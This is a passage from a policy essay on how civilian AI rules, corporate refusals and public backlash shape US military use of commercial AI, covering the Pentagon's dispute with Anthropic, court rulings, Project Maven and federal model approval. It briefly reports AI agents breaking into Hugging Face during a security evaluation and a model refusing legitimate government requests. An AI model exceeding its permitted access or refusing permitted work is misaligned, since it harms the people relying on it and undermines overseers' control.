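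The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the model's development, its sale and the company's own use of it, or it could be limited to particular users or purposes. The secretary could therefore take a model away from the public while letting the armed forces keep it, even without an exemption in the law.

The other two bills would go further. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the Trump administration already does in practice. The SAFE AI Act, by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office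 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft.

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a national-security exemption in any of the three bills, but their short comparison could have left one out, and Congress could add one later. For supporters of a broad law, the wording of such an exemption may matter as much as the safety standards. If it covered only military decisions about how to use a model, the developer would still have to meet the standards, but if it covered any model supplied to the Pentagon, a company might avoid them by winning a defense contract.

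Any of the bills could also stall. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

### How civilian rules reach the military

Deborah Cheverton (2025) argues in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, that defense officials are wrong to assume an exemption will protect them. She considers the boundary of such an exemption "at best" porous because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

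She describes three ways that civilian rules could affect the armed forces. They could change which products companies offer, leaving the military with fewer or weaker models to buy. Judges could interpret civilian law to cover the military's activities away from the battlefield, for example in a dispute over a contract or an injury. Rules could also make military systems riskier or more expensive to develop. Limits on police surveillance, for instance, might shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies also want, and privacy or copyright law could restrict the data companies use to train models.

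Cheverton wrote to persuade defense officials to take part in debates about civilian regulation. PrimerAI, which sells AI to military and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper, and she treats most of these effects as drawbacks. People who want to restrain military AI could see the same effects as opportunities. Most of them are forecasts, however, and the paper explains how a rule could affect the military but offers less evidence that one has.

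Events since then have made the first route more plausible. According to the Axios report, Anthropic has said the FTC investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. That change would affect every customer unless the company kept a separate version for the government. The SAFE AI Act's limits on development would have a larger effect, because the Pentagon can't buy a model that companies aren't allowed to train.

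How much civilian AI rules affect the military depends largely on whether they restrict building a model or only selling it to the public. If they restricted only public sales, a company could still build the model and supply it to the armed forces.

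## Military dependence on commercial AI companies

The American government designed its own nuclear weapons, owned the factories and paid for everything, but it buys frontier AI models from companies that built them with investors' money, mainly for other customers. A campaign that hurt those companies' revenue, staffing or data centers could therefore affect the armed forces too, whereas a boycott of nuclear electricity could not have stopped the weapons program. But the companies also need the government's goodwill, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish a supplier that refused its terms.

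### Who pays for the models

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spread evenly over eight quarters, the maximum comes to $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported that November from a securities filing. If the agreement had still been running, it would have supplied at most

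$25 million / $17 billion ≈ 0.15 percent

of that revenue. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours.

The gap was smaller when the agreement began, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. Anthropic also sold to the government through other contractors, so its total military income was higher. Still, the yearly amounts are of very different sizes:

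| Spending or income | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, at its maximum | $0.1 billion |
| All four companies' agreements, at their maximum | $0.4 billion |
| US nuclear weapons activities, requested for fiscal 2027 | $27 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace | $68 billion |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | up to $740 billion |

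The last figure is the sum of the companies' spending plans that Fortune reported in October 2026. It includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but it is about half the defense budget the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

Much of this money is a bet on future customers. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its current pace, and it can meet them only if civilian sales keep growing quickly. A utility with a half-built reactor also depended on future sales to meet its commitments, while the Air Force has never depended on sales.

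### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. It was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contracts. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had already delivered.

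In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that lawmakers had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans when they wrote surveillance law.

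The Pentagon thought that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. There is a good democratic argument for this, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose targets. But a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because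 they treated the company as both dangerous and essential.

Amodei refused. That Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. Other agencies obeyed at once. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

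Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Those limits relied heavily on existing law and on Pentagon policy, which a later defense secretary could change. After complaints from users and staff, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." Some customers seem to have agreed, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

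The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4, the day the company received its formal notice. That day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had no real evidence that the company might sabotage its model. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. She also noted that the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is very good at finding security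 flaws.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

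Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model in the field. But a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without anyone intervening. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas's concern was therefore reasonable, although it applies to every company's models and the Pentagon tests each one before using it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

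Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its sensitive systems, but Lin's order prevents the government from banning Claude at every agency or telling military contractors to avoid the company altogether. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, with support from 17 former national security officials of both parties. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree. It had not yet decided, and the designation remained in force.

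Meanwhile the military was replacing Claude. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on a single model a mistake. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official mainly blamed the government's portal, which could not yet run AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the new models were worse.

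Anthropic's refusal was a new kind of access point, but competitors were ready to replace Claude, so it didn't keep AI from the military. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company to drop them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies still supply the Pentagon.

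Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Civilian customers allowed the company to survive a fight with the Pentagon that might have ruined an ordinary defense contractor.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier once before. Project Maven, which it began in 2017, used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google employees learned of the company's role in early 2018, thousands signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

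Google could easily afford to lose the Pentagon contract, which was worth about $9 million at first, while its parent company's yearly revenue was over $110 billion. Losing skilled engineers would have hurt the company more, because they were scarce and could find other jobs. The employees had more influence over Google than peace activists had over the government's weapons laboratories, where staff had chosen to work on bombs.

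Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, became the main contractor, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. By early 2026 Palantir's Maven system was using Anthropic's Claude. After the dispute with Anthropic, the system switched to other models, including ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Two of the most prominent refusals in military AI therefore affected the same program. Both changed who supplied it without ending it, a displacement much like the move to underground nuclear testing.

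In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Its Gemini model was already on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal when ChatGPT and Grok were added in August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley. Managers had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

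### Federal approval of new models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Officials test a model against a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. According to the order, this process is not a mandatory license.

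Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can hardly treat the process as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

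The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* had taken the opposite view of the June order, describing it as timid. That is a fair reading of the order's text, but the government's treatment of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 fits a licensing system better.

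The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that an agency could first prefer bidders whose models have gone through the federal tests, and later require the tests for any sale. A contractor that uses another company's model could then pass the requirement on to the developer. Under a separate presidential memorandum, defense and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies.

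The government can use at least some models that it or their developers withhold from the public. According to news reports cited in court records, the NSA began deploying Mythos around April 2026, when Anthropic was offering it only to selected partners. Under the June order, the government's cybersecurity agency must also help other agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate. Export controls mainly restrict foreign users, so American agencies could presumably keep using Mythos after the public lost access. It is unclear whether an intelligence agency could use a new model in its operations during the 30 days or only test it.

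In this process, an intelligence agency helps decide which commercial models need special treatment, using a standard the public can't see. A company that objects may have little to challenge in court. The process has no equivalent to the public license hearing for a power station.

### Data centers and federal land

The public can more easily challenge the data centers where companies train and run AI models. A large data center needs land, electricity and often water, so it may need permission from several local bodies. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated in 2025 that opponents had helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion. Like the neighbors of planned reactors, these opponents worried more about electricity bills, water and noise than about the technology itself. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both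 parties took up the complaint about bills before the 2026 midterms.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center called Project Blue after residents objected to its use of water and power. Its developer then pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water. Local opposition often moves a data center rather than stopping it, because data center developers usually have many possible sites, unlike reactor developers.

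Federal land gives companies another option. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make suitable federal sites available for data centers, including sites on military bases. The Department of Energy offered four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River. That October the Air Force offered to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, one of which was Davis-Monthan in Tucson. The Air Force said it wanted to use idle land, and there is no good evidence that it was trying to get around the council's vote.

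Cities generally cannot apply their zoning rules on federal land, though federal environmental law still requires a review. If a data center on a military base bought power from a local utility, a state commission could still consider the effect on other customers. The data center could avoid this by generating its own power, perhaps with one of the small reactors that the Defense Department can approve without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These sites could be useful to companies, but they are unlikely to replace hundreds of billions of dollars of private construction.

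### If only consumer AI were restricted

A strong backlash could lead governments to restrict public access to AI while armed forces keep buying it. The best argument for expecting this is that it would be easy. The European Union's AI law already exempts military use, and an American official could tell a company to withdraw a model from the public while it continued to supply the Pentagon.

The June controls on Mythos and Fable are the best evidence that this could happen. The government took both models away from the public while federal agencies were working with Anthropic on how to use Mythos. However, the administration acted because of the models' hacking abilities, not because of a public campaign, and the restriction didn't last. A newer version of Fable was on general sale by November.

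Restricting consumer use of AI would not necessarily cost a developer much revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so it could lose its individual subscribers and still finance new models. OpenAI depends more on consumers, but a ban limited to companion chatbots or to use by children would hardly affect either company's ability to supply the military.

### If both slowed down

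A slowdown in commercial AI could also slow military AI. If voters or courts made AI much less profitable, investors would stop paying for the largest training runs, and the Pentagon's present contracts could not replace that funding. Blocking enough data centers would also affect both, because the same chips can train models for commercial and military customers. Engineers could also refuse military work or leave the industry. Michael's complaint about relying on one model shows that the military knows how much it depends on companies it doesn't control.

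A slowdown would probably not affect civilian and military users equally. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', so consumers would face a shortage of computing power first. The military could also keep running the models it already had, much as the nuclear arsenal relied on old plutonium cores. But a language model can fall behind its rivals within months, whereas a warhead from 1985 is still a formidable weapon. A long enough decline in civilian investment would therefore affect the military too.

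There has been no clear case of this yet. The Maven protest removed one company from one program, and local opposition has delayed data centers without stopping the growth in computing. Limits on training models or a collapse in investment would be more direct routes, and investment could collapse even without a backlash.

### If the government built its own

A government that could no longer rely on companies might build frontier models itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. Supporters can argue that a government would not let a rival move ahead just because consumers had turned against AI. The government could also keep the work secret.

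Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials are willing to consider forcing AI companies to cooperate. The government also has secure sites, large supercomputers and experience with secret research. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to run its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, but running a company's model on a government machine is much easier than training a better model.

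Cost and staffing are the main obstacles to a government-built AI program. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much in under three weeks. A government program could be much smaller than the whole industry, and Congress might fund it in an emergency, but it would also need engineers who earn far more than civil servants. The government seems more likely to take over an existing company or direct its work than to start from nothing.

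This would probably be the worst outcome for people who want to restrain military AI. They would lose the influence that customers and employees now have, and a secret program would leave them with little to inspect.

### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the reasoning behind comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads slowly and whose effects depend on how people use it. They doubt that governments could confine AI to a few trusted organizations, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread. Enriched uranium is hard to make, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If they are right, a consumer ban or a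 closed government program would work less well than its supporters hope.

Unlike reactors in the 1970s, AI of a given quality has been getting cheaper quickly, and demand is growing. Households still got the same electricity after their utility cancelled a reactor, but people who use a chatbot every day would notice if the government took it away, so restricting AI could itself cause a backlash.

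Others think the comparison is too optimistic for military AI because a single disaster could discredit the whole field. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, warned in February 2026 that commercial pressure to release poorly tested AI made a disaster like the *Hindenburg* a real possibility. The German airship's fire in New Jersey in 1937 ended public confidence in passenger airships. But the US Navy used more than a hundred smaller airships, filled with helium instead of flammable hydrogen, to hunt submarines and escort convoys in the Second World War, and kept some until the 1960s.

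AI has already had a small test of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. California sued the company in November, but the Pentagon had added ChatGPT to its portal at the end of August, after the break-in was public. Nobody died, so the episode is weak evidence of how governments would react to a catastrophe.

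How a disaster affected the military's use of AI would depend largely on whether the military used the same faulty technology. The Chernobyl disaster helped to close Hanford's plutonium reactor because the two reactors had similar designs, while the Navy kept its reactors running after Three Mile Island. A disaster caused by a badly designed consumer app would give generals little reason to stop using the app's underlying model. But if the model itself had behaved dangerously in a way its developer couldn't explain, the military's copy would probably have the same flaw.
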